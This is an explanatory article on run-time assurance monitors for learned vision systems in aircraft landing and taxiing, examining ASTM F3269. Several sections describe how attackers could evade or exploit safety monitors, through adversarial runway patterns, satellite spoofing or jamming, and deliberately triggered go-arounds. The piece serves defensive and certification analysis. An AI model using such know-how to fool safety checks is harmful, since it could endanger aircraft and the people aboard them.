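# Run-time assurance for learned vision in aircraft, and how it fares against deliberate attack

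## What is run-time assurance, and why is it proposed for learned vision in aircraft?

Run-time assurance (RTA) is a way to keep a system safe while it relies on a component that nobody has been able to certify. A separate, simpler mechanism checks the component or the behaviour of the whole system during operation, and switches to a fallback when the check fails. Aircraft engineers have proposed RTA for several kinds of software too complex to verify before flight, including neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples.

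*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a simple case, in which a taxiing aircraft steers using a network that estimates from camera images how far it has strayed from the centreline of the taxiway or runway. Several monitors estimate the same distance by other means, such as satellite navigation and inertial sensors, and their estimates can trigger a command to slow down or stop. Collins Aerospace based its demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and gave the network a simulated defect. Cofer's two safety requirements are that the aircraft must stay on the pavement and that it should not stop on the runway unnecessarily, because it would block the next aircraft.

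Landing leaves less room for error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a network to find known points on the runway, such as its corners, in a camera image. The system calculates the aircraft's position geometrically from those points, and a run-time check rejects sets of points that do not fit the runway's known shape. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an error of more than two pixels can shift the computed position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the flight path.

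In ASTM F3269, an industry standard for this kind of architecture, the network is called the complex function, the check is called the safety monitor and the fallback is called the recovery function. The recovery function can be braking on a taxiway, but an aircraft on approach cannot stop, so it needs a fallback it can carry out in the air.

### Assurance before flight

Engineers usually establish that avionics are safe before flight. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) defines assurance as justified confidence that a system works as intended, based on evidence from its development. Three documents describe most of that evidence for civil aircraft. ARP4754A covers the aircraft and its systems, and it requires engineers to work out the effects of each function's failure and give the function an assurance level, with A for functions whose failure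 would be catastrophic. DO-178C covers the software and DO-254 the electronic hardware, and both become stricter as the level rises.

Testing alone cannot provide this confidence. The target for large passenger aircraft is no more than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour, or one in a billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 114 years to log a billion hours, and even no catastrophic failures in that time would be weak evidence that the target had been met. The safety argument therefore relies heavily on how engineers built the system.

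In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe describes how engineers refine requirements into a specification precise enough to check. The specification gives the starting conditions, ψ, and the required result, φ. A system S is correct if, whenever ψ holds and S runs, S ends in a state where φ holds. Any behaviour that violates φ counts as undesired. At each step from requirement to code, engineers must show which requirement the step serves, a property called traceability.

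The tests then have to exercise the code thoroughly, and for the most critical software DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must reach every entry and exit point, produce every outcome of each decision, make each condition in a decision both true and false, and show that each condition can change the decision by itself. A line such as "if the aircraft is on the ground and slower than 30 knots" therefore needs several tests. If requirements-based tests leave some code unexecuted, either a requirement is missing or the code does something nobody asked for. Cofer stresses that DO-178C requires confidence in the "absence of unintended functionality" as well as confidence that the software does its job.

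A trained vision network fails at the first step, because there is no φ. Goodloe gives the example of a bird classifier, where an engineer may have many gigabytes of pictures and still be unable to write down what makes one a picture of a cardinal. Similarly, nobody has a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when the image contains a runway with its near corner at a given spot. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath also observe, in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, that developers typically train vision networks on labelled data without any formal requirements.

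Traceability is also lost. A network's source code is generic arithmetic, and a large collection of numbers set during training makes it a runway finder. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes the second CoDANN report, a study of design assurance for neural networks, which calls the link from requirements to implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper also argues that such systems may give different outputs for identical inputs, which applies to systems that sample their outputs at random, as chatbots do. A runway detector with fixed weights will normally return the same answer for the same image, but nobody can say in advance what it will return for a new one.

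Test coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network. Its code has little branching, so a modest set of test images can activate every artificial neuron, and Goodloe considers the result nearly meaningless. The remaining evidence is the network's score on images that the developers held back from training. Valentin and Bruvik's group object that it is hard to tell from this score whether a network has learned what a runway looks like or has picked up an accidental regularity of the image collection, such as haze or colour grading.

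This problem does not affect every network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) deals with collision avoidance, where an enormous table holds the correct advice for each encounter and the network compresses it. Because the table serves as the specification, engineers can run the network on every entry and, wherever it errs, store the correct answer in a smaller table that overrides the network. The smaller table stays manageable because a suitable network gets at least 97% of the data right. No such table exists for camera images. Christensen and colleagues note that others have fitted learned components into the conventional process up to level C for selected applications, including a classifier of runway signs, but they judge the standard methods insufficient above that level. A network that guides a landing with no pilot able to correct it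 would very likely belong above level C.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed guidance for gathering evidence about the learning process. Run-time assurance is a different approach that leaves the network largely unexplained.

### Simplex and its passage into aviation

The idea began in the 1990s, when operators of industrial and defence systems wanted to install new components, often bought from outside vendors, without risking a shutdown. *Evolving dependable real-time systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1996) reviewed an architecture called Simplex that would let them do so despite the bugs that new components inevitably bring. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied it to a control system for depositing thin films in semiconductor manufacturing, with the aim of changing the controller while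 the plant kept running.

Lui Sha, who co-wrote both papers, summed up the principle in the title of a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In a dissertation Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if they restrict it to rearranging the list, without adding, deleting or altering items. A short check then shows whether the result is in order. If it is not, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person sorted the list in its place.

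Control is harder to check than sorting, because often no one can tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha therefore checks only whether the command would leave the system in a state from which the simple controller can still stabilise it. If it would, the system carries out the command, whether or not it is correct. He cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the region that the secondary one can handle.

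Simplex reached aviation research under a second name, run-time assurance. In *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems*, Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues (2013) credit the original concept to two companies, Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin, and describe it as similar to Simplex. The US Air Force Research Laboratory led their study, which started from the problem that software could do more than anyone could certify. Offline verification required engineers to examine every possible state of a system, and software that adapts or perceives its surroundings has a close to infinite number of states. If a run-time mechanism could provably bound the system's behaviour, much of the verification would shift to that mechanism, which is small enough to analyse.

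Civil aviation followed within a few years. In *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*, Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to autopilots for small civil aeroplanes. Their group included staff of the Air Force laboratory, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The first edition of F3269, for unmanned aircraft, appeared in 2017. NASA and the FAA also sought industry research on alternatives to the usual development process. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* reports on one such effort, a paper study of flight and propulsion control for an electric aircraft that takes off vertically. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, give a more practical reason for run-time assurance, which is that manufacturers buy many components off the shelf, and the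 DO-178C or DO-254 evidence for those components often does not exist.

One system of this kind has been saving lives for years, though with a human pilot in place of the complex function. Hobbs and colleagues report that in May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive.

Run-time assurance (RTA) is attractive for learned vision because, according to Hobbs and colleagues, the proof of the safety mechanism does not get harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. A developer could retrain the network on new airports and keep the proof. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that RTA should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it.

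Cofer himself asks whether engineers can really define a monitor and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network. A monitor, like a test, needs a checkable specification. Goodloe points out that software can check at run time whether an aircraft is inside a permitted area, but cannot check whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. The taxiing design avoids this problem by checking the aircraft's distance from the centreline, which engineers can define. Three monitors estimate this distance with conventional algorithms, one from satellite navigation, one from inertial sensors and one by detecting the centreline in camera images. A fourth checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, which helps the system recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. The safety check is only as trustworthy as the distance estimates, one of which, like the network,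 relies on images.

### Errors that somebody chooses

All of this work grew out of concern about bugs, poor training data and unfamiliar conditions. Deliberate attack is a different problem, and discussing it requires defining some terms.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. The change may be too small for a person to notice. Goodloe gives the usual definition of the opposite property, robustness. A classifier N is robust at an image x₀, within a distance δ, if

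‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ implies N(x) = N(x₀) for every image x.

The condition fails if any x near x₀ receives a different label. It is one of the few properties of a vision network that engineers can write down and check, which partly explains the attention it gets. But it only requires the label to stay the same near x₀, so a network can meet it with a wrong label. For a network that outputs a position, the corresponding failure is a small change in the image that moves the estimate a long way.

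In a physical attack on a camera's view, the attacker changes the scene or the light that reaches the lens, for example by marking the ground or projecting a pattern, without tampering with the aircraft's electronics. The attacker needs access to the scene or a line of sight to the camera, and the attack has to work despite changes in distance, angle and weather.

In an autopilot disconnect, the autopilot stops controlling the aircraft and the pilot has to fly by hand, often at short notice. In a go-around, the crew or the autopilot abandons a landing, adds power and climbs away, usually to make another approach. Pilots train for both, but a disconnect adds to their workload, a go-around uses extra fuel and time, and the aircraft still has to land after either one.

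What separates an attacker's error from an ordinary one is arithmetic. Reliability engineering begins with a rate. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on Sha's slides, gives the usual formula, in which a component with failure rate λ has the probability

R(t) = e^(−λt)

of working throughout a mission of length t. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a ten-hour flight carries a risk of about one in a hundred million. Rates of this kind also combine. Take some invented numbers: a network misplaces the runway on one approach in a thousand, and the monitor overlooks one such error in a million. If chance alone decides which errors the monitor overlooks, a dangerous error gets through on one approach in a billion.

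Fog and glare cause errors at random, but an attacker will look for errors that the monitor misses. The monitor catches none of those, and an attack that works once may well work again on every aircraft with the same software. Multiplying the vision system's error rate by the monitor's miss rate therefore doesn't give the probability of an undetected error under attack. Estimating how often people attack aircraft wouldn't fix the calculation, because that frequency depends on motive and opportunity and can jump within a week if a working method becomes public. It isn't a property of the aircraft, so flight testing can't measure it, and in this sense adversarial errors have no rate, unlike random ones.

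In their 2025 landing system, Valentin, Katz and colleagues treat the network's errors as random. They model the errors as Gaussian (a bell curve), on the grounds that they come from many independent sources, such as camera noise and changes in lighting. That argument is reasonable for those sources, and their calibration results support it, but an attacker's changes need not be independent of one another. The paper lists poor visibility, corrupted labels and model failures as causes of faulty predictions, but not deliberate attack.

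Simplex is less exposed than this may suggest. The guarantee in the sorting example doesn't depend on how often the fast program fails, because it covers every output the program could produce. Hobbs and colleagues claim the same for a fully assured RTA mechanism, which they say keeps the system safe regardless of the primary controller. Such a guarantee ought to hold against deliberate attack too. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) used Simplex to protect a physical plant after malicious software had taken over its complex controller. The design moved the safety controller and switching logic to separate, trusted hardware, and added a detector that measures how long the control program takes to run. But the attacker in *S3A* has to execute code, whereas a misleading pattern on a runway leaves every onboard computer running the program its makers installed.

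The guarantee also has conditions, which Sha states relative to "a given fault model", a list of the things that may go wrong. The simple component has to work correctly despite all of them. In an aircraft, the monitor and the recovery function depend on measurements of the aircraft's position and motion. If an attacker can corrupt those measurements, or if the monitor observes the same scene as the network, the fault model may not cover what happens. The first question is therefore whether an attacker can cause harm that the monitor misses. The second arises even if the monitor never misses anything. A mechanism that takes control away from the network whenever a threshold is crossed will do so for anyone who can push the system over that threshold. It is an open question whether an attacker could use this to halt aircraft on runways, disconnect autopilots and force landing aircraft to go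 around.

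## What does ASTM F3269 require, and does it cover attacks?

ASTM International's committees of manufacturers, regulators and researchers write voluntary technical standards. Its committee on unmanned aircraft approved the first edition of F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*, in September 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, followed in July 2021 and is more than twice as long.

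The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269 dropped the words "flight" and "unmanned" from its title, and an account by Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, suggests why. They warn that people easily mistake run-time assurance for a way of certifying flight controllers. The same architecture could surround an algorithm that merges sensor readings, or an engine control, without necessarily affecting the aircraft's path. The new edition therefore uses the term "Larger System" for whatever the designer is trying to keep safe, which may be the whole aircraft or only its propulsion. The drafters also took comments from ASTM's general aviation committee, and the new scope allows some uses on crewed aircraft and in ground systems.

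Even so, the 2021 introduction is still written for people seeking approval for an unmanned aircraft. A team certifying a vision-based landing system for an airliner could use the architecture, but that would be at the limit of what the committee intended.

The revision also changed the definition of a complex function. In 2017 the term meant software whose behaviour is difficult to predict, with machine learning among the examples. ASTM's redline of the two editions (2021) shows that definition replaced by one covering any software or hardware that has not gone through accepted aerospace development practices, however predictable it may be. A vision network fits both definitions. The 2021 edition also lets the monitor watch the complex function's output, the aircraft, or both, whereas in 2017 its sole purpose was to watch the state of the aircraft. This helps with a landing network, because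 a monitor that reads the estimated position can reject a bad estimate before the aircraft begins to follow it.

The 2017 edition predicted that F3269 would become an acceptable means of showing compliance with aviation rules. Nine years later, neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have formally accepted it. When the FAA accepts an industry standard for general use, it publishes a notice that names the edition and lists any changes. For example, *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) accepted ASTM F3264-24 for normal category aeroplanes, the smaller types covered by Part 23 of the FAA's rules. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports that the FAA accepted the next edition of F3264 in November 2026, for 65 sections of Part 23. The article mentions stall behaviour, structures, batteries and lightning protection, but not run-time assurance.

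F3269 is not in EASA's table of recognised methods and standards for light drones, *Formulation of means of compliance to Special Condition Light UAS in the frame of EASA DVR projects*. ASTM still listed the 2021 edition, F3269-21, as active in March 2026, and the online catalogue GlobalSpec showed no newer edition in June. Designers can still use the standard, because both agencies let applicants propose their own means of compliance, but they have to persuade the authority project by project.

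### The four assured components

An RTA system under F3269 consists of the complex function and four components that the designer must assure: the input manager, the safety monitor, the switch and one or more recovery functions. Their roles are easiest to see in a landing where a network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images.

Data from the rest of the aircraft arrives in two streams. One contains only assured data, for which enough evidence exists "to demonstrate that an acceptable level of rigor has been met". The other may contain anything else. Both streams enter the input manager, which removes or corrects impossible values in the unassured data, checks all the data for consistency, and passes on only the data that the monitor and the recovery function need. It must also attach figures for the quality of its outputs, such as update rate, accuracy, precision and latency.

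The monitor compares its inputs with the trigger threshold and sends the switch one instruction, which names the source that should control the output. The switch may take that instruction only from the monitor, and it must pass on exactly one output at all times. The recovery function, here a go-around, may accept only assured data from the input manager, so that a fault in the network's data cannot spread to the fallback.

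The network's output goes straight to the switch. If the monitor judges that output directly, a copy also goes to the monitor through the input manager, which checks it for malformed numbers first. Nagarajan and colleagues report that the working group was still debating this route while the draft was out for ballot, but the published edition adopted it. F3269 sets no rules for the camera images that reach the network, because the other components are supposed to keep the aircraft safe whatever the network does with them.

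A monitor may contain several subfunctions, each with its own method and inputs. Since they can disagree, the designer must add an arbitrator that weighs their recommendations and makes one choice. When several recovery functions are available, the monitor needs an order of priority, and ASTM suggests choosing the one with the lowest-risk outcome.

### Where the system may operate

The architecture protects the aircraft only where it has both a working monitor and a working fallback. F3269 turns this into a calculation that the designer must carry out. For each recovery function i, the designer works out the set D_RFi of operating points at which that function can keep the aircraft safe. For each monitor j, the set D_Mj contains the points at which the monitor can detect misbehaviour. The coverage of the RTA system is then

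D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …).

The symbol ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only the points that two sets share. A point is therefore in the coverage if at least one recovery function and at least one monitor work there.

In an invented example where height is the only variable, an aircraft descends from 1,000 feet with two recovery functions and three monitors. The recovery functions are a go-around that works down to 50 feet and braking that works on the ground. The monitors are a comparison with satellite navigation that works from 1,000 to 200 feet, a check of the runway's shape in the image that works from 400 to 100 feet, and a centreline check that works on the ground. Coverage is the overlap between what the monitors cover together and what the recovery functions cover, which here is 1,000 to 100 feet and the ground. Between 100 and 50 feet, a go-around would still work,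 but no monitor works there to trigger it. From 50 feet to touchdown, no monitor or recovery function works.

The coverage in this example has two separate pieces, which the standard expressly allows, but the designer must ensure that the RTA system operates only inside them. Nagarajan and colleagues describe two ways to deal with a gap. The designer can develop another monitor or recovery function to fill it, or forbid the complex function from operating there. The aircraft in the example would need either a better low-altitude monitor and a recovery function that works below 50 feet, or a pilot to fly the last 100 feet.

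The sets contain operating points, not kinds of error. A real designer would define those points by speed, attitude, distance and other variables as well as height. Suppose the only monitor available at 150 feet detects sideways errors but misses errors along the flight path. Whether 150 feet belongs in the monitor's set then depends on how the designer defines misbehaviour. Small image errors shift the computed position mostly along the flight path, so a careless definition could count 150 feet as covered while leaving a landing network's most likely error unmonitored. An attacker, who can choose the kind of error, could exploit the same gap.

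### Four things that can happen

F3269 describes four scenarios, all of which begin with the complex function in control and the system inside the trigger threshold. A taxiing aircraft can show how they differ. In this example, which uses invented distances, the threshold is three metres from the centreline and the predefined bound is the edge of the pavement, eight metres from the centreline.

In scenario (a), the aircraft stays within three metres of the centreline and the network keeps control. In scenario (b), it drifts to three and a half metres, a recovery function slows it and steers it back, and the network takes over again. In scenario (c), the aircraft crosses the three-metre threshold and the recovery function stays in control, either because it cannot bring the aircraft back or because the network's output remains unacceptable. The aircraft perhaps stops four metres from the centreline.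 In scenario (d), the recovery function fails to hold the aircraft, which rolls past eight metres onto the grass.

Only scenario (d) is a failure of the RTA system. The region between the threshold and the bound is there for the recovery function to use, and the next section discusses how wide it has to be. F3269 counts an unnecessary stop on a runway, which is scenario (c), as safe operation, even though Cofer's taxiing system had to avoid such stops.

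To damage the aircraft, an attacker has to cause scenario (d), which every assured component exists to prevent. But scenario (c), in which every component has worked correctly, is enough to close a runway.

### Requirements and advice

F3269 uses "shall" for requirements, which a designer must meet to claim compliance, and "should" for recommendations, which are optional. The table lists the rules that matter most for a landing system.

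| Rule in F3269-21 | Force |
|---|---|
| Develop the four components to the assurance level in the specification | shall |
| Calculate the coverage and operate only within it | shall |
| Define bounds, and a threshold that lets recovery succeed before the bounds | shall |
| Activate a suitable recovery function when the threshold is exceeded | shall |
| Quantify delays from sensor input to the end of recovery, and address them | shall |
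| Prevent harmful transients when the source of the output changes | shall |
| Detect and handle failures of the four components | shall |
| Set the threshold so that the false alarm rate is acceptable | should |
| Prevent frequent switching between complex and recovery functions | should |
| Choose safety margins that keep the system within its boundaries | should |
| Consider whether recovery functions will be available | should |
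| Avoid using RTA to make up for a poorly designed complex function | should |

Among the numbered requirements for recovery functions, ASTM writes that a recovery function "should" inform the monitor when it cannot provide an output, which is only advice under the standard's definition of "should". However, a neighbouring requirement makes the designer ensure that an output is available when the monitor selects the function.

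The rule on assurance levels is the most expensive to meet. As Nagarajan and colleagues explain it, the designer must develop the RTA components to the level that the complex function's job would require under conventional certification. If a landing function needs level A, so do the input manager, the monitor, the switch and the go-around. The recovery function may perform less well than the network, but it has to work safely throughout the network's range of operation. F3269 words the rule less directly, requiring the components to meet the level in the specification of the Larger System. That level comes from a safety assessment of what would happen if the complex function failed.

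Designers don't have to treat the network as a complete unknown, though. Nagarajan and colleagues adopt the idea, from earlier work on autopilots, that a complex function can earn partial credit for whatever development assurance it already has.

The rules on false alarms are much weaker. F3269 sets no maximum rate and gives no method for calculating one. It recommends that the designer choose a threshold that keeps the rate acceptable, and that the specification of the Larger System define "acceptable". The 2017 edition advised manufacturers to minimise false or nuisance triggers because they "undermine user confidence in the system and impact operational efficiency". That advice was not binding either, and the 2021 edition dropped the explanation.

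The standard treats frequent switching, or chattering, similarly. If the network's output hovers around the threshold, control may switch between the network and the fallback many times a minute. The designer must ensure that no switch causes a harmful transient, but preventing rapid switching is only a best practice.

Together, these rules are stricter about missed dangers than about needless recoveries. The monitor must activate a recovery function when the aircraft crosses the threshold, and may not wait to see what happens. No mandatory rule limits how often it does this. A regulator or an airline could refuse a system that abandons one in ten good approaches, but would have to base the refusal on some other requirement. The committee had good reasons to put safety first, since a missed danger can kill people and a needless go-around usually doesn't. It was also writing mainly for drones,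 many of which can stop, hover or land early with little disruption.

### The pilot as the second fallback

The standard's appendices contain non-mandatory worked examples. Mike Vukas, a software specialist at the FAA, contributed the one closest to a learned landing system. Nagarajan and colleagues describe it as a machine-learning autopilot that continues to learn during flight and improves its performance. Its behavior may therefore change over time, while a conventional autopilot with the same authority would have to behave identically after every software check.

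The design protects the aircraft in two layers. If the learning autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the run-time assurance intervenes and an assured recovery function takes over. The pilot is the second layer, and can disengage the autopilot or take hold of the yoke. Vukas argues that this arrangement could let small aircraft carry useful equipment that would otherwise never get approval, because certifying it would be too difficult or expensive.

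This design is sensible for an aircraft with an alert pilot at the controls, who can see when the aircraft is not lined up with the runway. F3269's scope lets a person act as either the complex function or a recovery function. In another appendix example, automatic ground collision avoidance, the pilot is the unassured function and the machine is the fallback, which is realistic because a pilot can lose consciousness. ASTM adds there that a pilot's licence is a form of pedigree, but that human performance includes failure modes that the pedigree does not fully address.

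In one respect, the two layers help more against an attacker than against ordinary faults, because a pilot looking through the windscreen doesn't make the same mistakes as a neural network. But close to the ground, the pilot may have only seconds to notice the problem and take over. Aircraft without a pilot, which the committee chiefly had in mind, don't have the second layer. Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a German cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, so that it can't fly over a populated one. An attacker who could make the drone's monitor wrongly register a boundary crossing would bring it down.

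### Where an attacker fits into the standard

The definitions, best practices and requirements in F3269-21 cover unexpected behaviour, invalid data, failed components and delays, but do not mention anyone causing these on purpose. They contain no threat model, meaning a description of who might attack the system, what access they would have and what they would want. The word "security" appears once in the main body, in the list of keywords.

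As with Simplex, the aircraft is still protected against outputs that an attacker has caused, provided that the monitor detects every dangerous output within the coverage. The first difficulty is the data that the monitor and the recovery function depend on.

The input manager is supposed to guarantee that data. It must condition all unassured data and perform dynamic consistency checking on all data, which the standard defines as comparing independently measured variables using known models of behaviour. For example, it could compare the camera's estimate of position with the estimate from inertial sensors, using the fact that an aircraft cannot jump 300 metres between two images. A check of this kind could catch an attack on the camera alone.

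The examples in the standard are much more modest. In one, the input manager receives a 32-bit number from a magnetometer, a sensor that gives the aircraft's heading, and checks that the value lies between 0 and 360 degrees. In another, it receives a message from a different computer and checks its parity (a simple test for corrupted bits), its format and whether it arrived on time. ASTM places both under dynamic consistency, but neither compares two independent measurements. The standard includes that stronger technique later, in a passage on voting and estimation, but only as something designers "may" use.

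If an attacker places a pattern in the camera's view that makes the runway seem to begin in the wrong place, the camera still records the scene accurately. Every pixel has a legal value, the image has the right number of rows, the parity is correct and the image arrives on schedule. It passes every check in the examples because those checks detect only broken data.

A designer who reads the definition of consistency checking broadly would build the comparison with the inertial sensors, while one who follows the examples would build the parity check. Both could claim to meet the requirement, because it names no minimum set of checks, but their systems would fare very differently under attack.

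The word "assured" causes a subtler problem because in F3269 it describes the evidence behind a component. A satellite navigation receiver developed to level A can be a source of assured data, which needs no conditioning. But a forged satellite signal will make a working receiver calculate the wrong position without changing its development evidence. The input manager still has to check the position for consistency with other data, and whether that reveals the forgery again depends on what the designer chose to compare. The accuracy figure that the input manager attaches to its outputs does not help if the designer derived it from the receiver's normal errors.

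An attacker can also reduce the coverage without deceiving any part of the system. In the hypothetical approach above, the comparison with satellite navigation was the only monitor that worked between 1,000 and 400 feet. Jamming the satellite signal disables that monitor, and the remaining ones cover only 400 to 100 feet and the ground. F3269 requires the system to operate within its coverage and to handle the failure of a component, so the network can no longer be in control above 400 feet. The correct response would be a go-around or a handover to the pilot, which the attacker can force by jamming alone.

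More monitors would help keep the coverage intact, but they also give an attacker more ways to force a go-around. If the arbitrator always follows the lowest-risk recommendation, one monitor that recommends a go-around can override several that detect no problem, so the attacker needs to fool only the weakest monitor. The standard leaves the choice of arbitration rule to the designer.

Even the advice on false alarms doesn't account for what an attacker might do. A false alarm is a switch to the fallback while the network is behaving acceptably. If an attacker's pattern pushes the network over the threshold, the network is misbehaving and the monitor is right to intervene. Such an induced trip therefore doesn't count towards the false alarm rate. An aircraft could have a monitor with no false alarms and still be unable to land at an airport where someone keeps the pattern in place. A later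 section examines how practical such forced fallbacks are.

The 2017 edition suggested that repeated use of a recovery function during a single mission may indicate that the complex function is performing improperly. Recording repeated recoveries could also help reveal an attack, since several aircraft that abandon their approaches to the same runway in one afternoon may be responding to the same external cause. But the 2017 edition mentioned only a problem with the complex function, and ASTM deleted the passage in 2021.

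### Which rules deal with deliberate interference

Civil aviation handles security in separate documents. DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe) sets out an airworthiness security process, and DO-356A (ED-203A) describes methods for carrying it out. F3269 lists the related safety documents among its references, but not these security documents. A designer who followed only the listed documents would assess what happens when the landing network fails, but would not be instructed to consider who might cause that failure deliberately.

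The airworthiness security documents are chiefly about what regulators call intentional unauthorised electronic interaction. Malicious software and forged data-link messages easily fit that description. A painted pattern is harder to classify because it reaches the aircraft as light, through a camera that is working normally, and nobody has gained access to any electronic system. One could argue that the security process should cover it because it exploits a weakness in the software, or that it belongs with lasers and other hazards around the airport. The classification determines who is responsible for looking for such attacks on a vision network.

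EASA's table for light drones is similarly uneven. The agency has adopted a means of compliance for the security of the radio link between the drone and its operator, but lists the entry for the cyber aspects of the drone's systems and equipment in general as "ongoing". An applicant therefore has to negotiate a method for protecting what the aircraft perceives.

EASA has not finished its new rules on artificial intelligence. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal sets out general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a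 new version of its AI concept paper, which extends its guidance to advanced automation, including operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. In those operations, there may be no pilot in the cockpit to whom a monitor can hand control.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. It proposes to keep existing aviation requirements unless they prove inadequate, begin with lower-risk uses, and adopt suitable industry standards. It separates learned AI, which stays fixed after training, as a typical landing network does, from learning AI, which adapts in operation, as Vukas's autopilot does. The roadmap also says that the designer is responsible for the system and that nobody should speak of the AI as if it could be responsible. On these principles, the security assessment of a landing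 network would presumably start from the existing airworthiness security process, with additions where that process falls short.

The most detailed work on learned components comes from a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. Its draft, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, covers the development of aircraft systems that contain machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, lists information security as outside the scope of the first issue. The slides also limit that issue to models that engineers train on labelled examples and then freeze, and to functions at level C or below. A landing network could meet the training condition, but the first issue would not cover a function that needs level A.

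Some researchers still aim for Level A. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) builds a safety case for a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. The case is a structured argument about the finished system's properties. Another final report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, covers a 2021–2024 project that assessed several possible methods, including run-time assurance. Both are research reports, not accepted standards.

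The committee's slides also describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This definition works for ordinary errors, whose rate a test can estimate, but not for errors that an attacker chooses. Leaving security out of the first issue is consistent with this view, but it postpones the problem of attacks.

The committee recognised the gap, and in July 2025 its EUROCAE side approved a subgroup on information security. The subgroup plans to start by analysing what existing guidance lacks. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with the target date moved from June to 31 December. A separate report on information security concerns for AI-based aviation systems was also a draft, with the same target date.

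F3269 does not link a security assessment to the monitor's false alarm rate. Suppose security engineers discover that anyone with a projector and a view of the approach can push a landing network over its trigger threshold. They might classify the finding as minor, because the monitor responds correctly and the aircraft goes around safely. The safety engineers would see no false alarm, and so no reason to revisit the threshold. F3269 would not require the designer to change anything.

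## How does the switch keep the aircraft safe?

A fallback can only save an aircraft if it takes over early enough. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. Similarly, an aircraft can be within its predefined bounds but already certain to cross them. The monitor has to act while there is still room to recover, and the designer has to work out how much room recovery needs.

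### Three sets, each inside the last

A system's state, written x, is the list of quantities that determine what it can do next. For an aircraft on the ground, these include its position, speed and heading. The safety argument rests on three sets of states:

- The safe set, S, contains every state within the predefined bounds.
- The recoverable set, R, contains the states from which the fallback, if it took over immediately, would keep the aircraft in S from then on.
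- The trigger set, T, contains the states in which the monitor leaves the network in control. The designer makes T small enough that the aircraft will still be in R when the fallback takes effect, despite delays and measurement errors.

Each set lies inside the one before it, so T ⊆ R ⊆ S. The trigger threshold is the edge of T. F3269 requires such a threshold but leaves the calculation to the designer. The names vary in the research literature. Hobbs and colleagues, for example, call S the "constraint set" and R the "safe set".

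The proof assumes that the aircraft starts in T. While it stays there, it is within the bounds, whatever the network commands. If it leaves T, the monitor detects this at its next check and hands control to the fallback. The designer chose T so that the aircraft is still in R at that moment, and by the definition of R, the fallback then keeps it in S. As in Sha's sorting example, the proof does not depend on what caused a bad command.

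R depends on both the aircraft and the fallback. Stronger brakes make R larger, while a weak fallback makes it smaller, so the monitor must intervene earlier. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves, and most of the work in designing a monitor is finding a large set with this property.

### A taxiing aircraft

Suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s with its nose pointing 20 degrees away from the centreline, and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. The fallback brakes in a straight line at 1.5 m/s². The trigger threshold, measured as a distance from the centreline, is

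d = 10 − (v²/2a) sin θ − v t sin θ − e,

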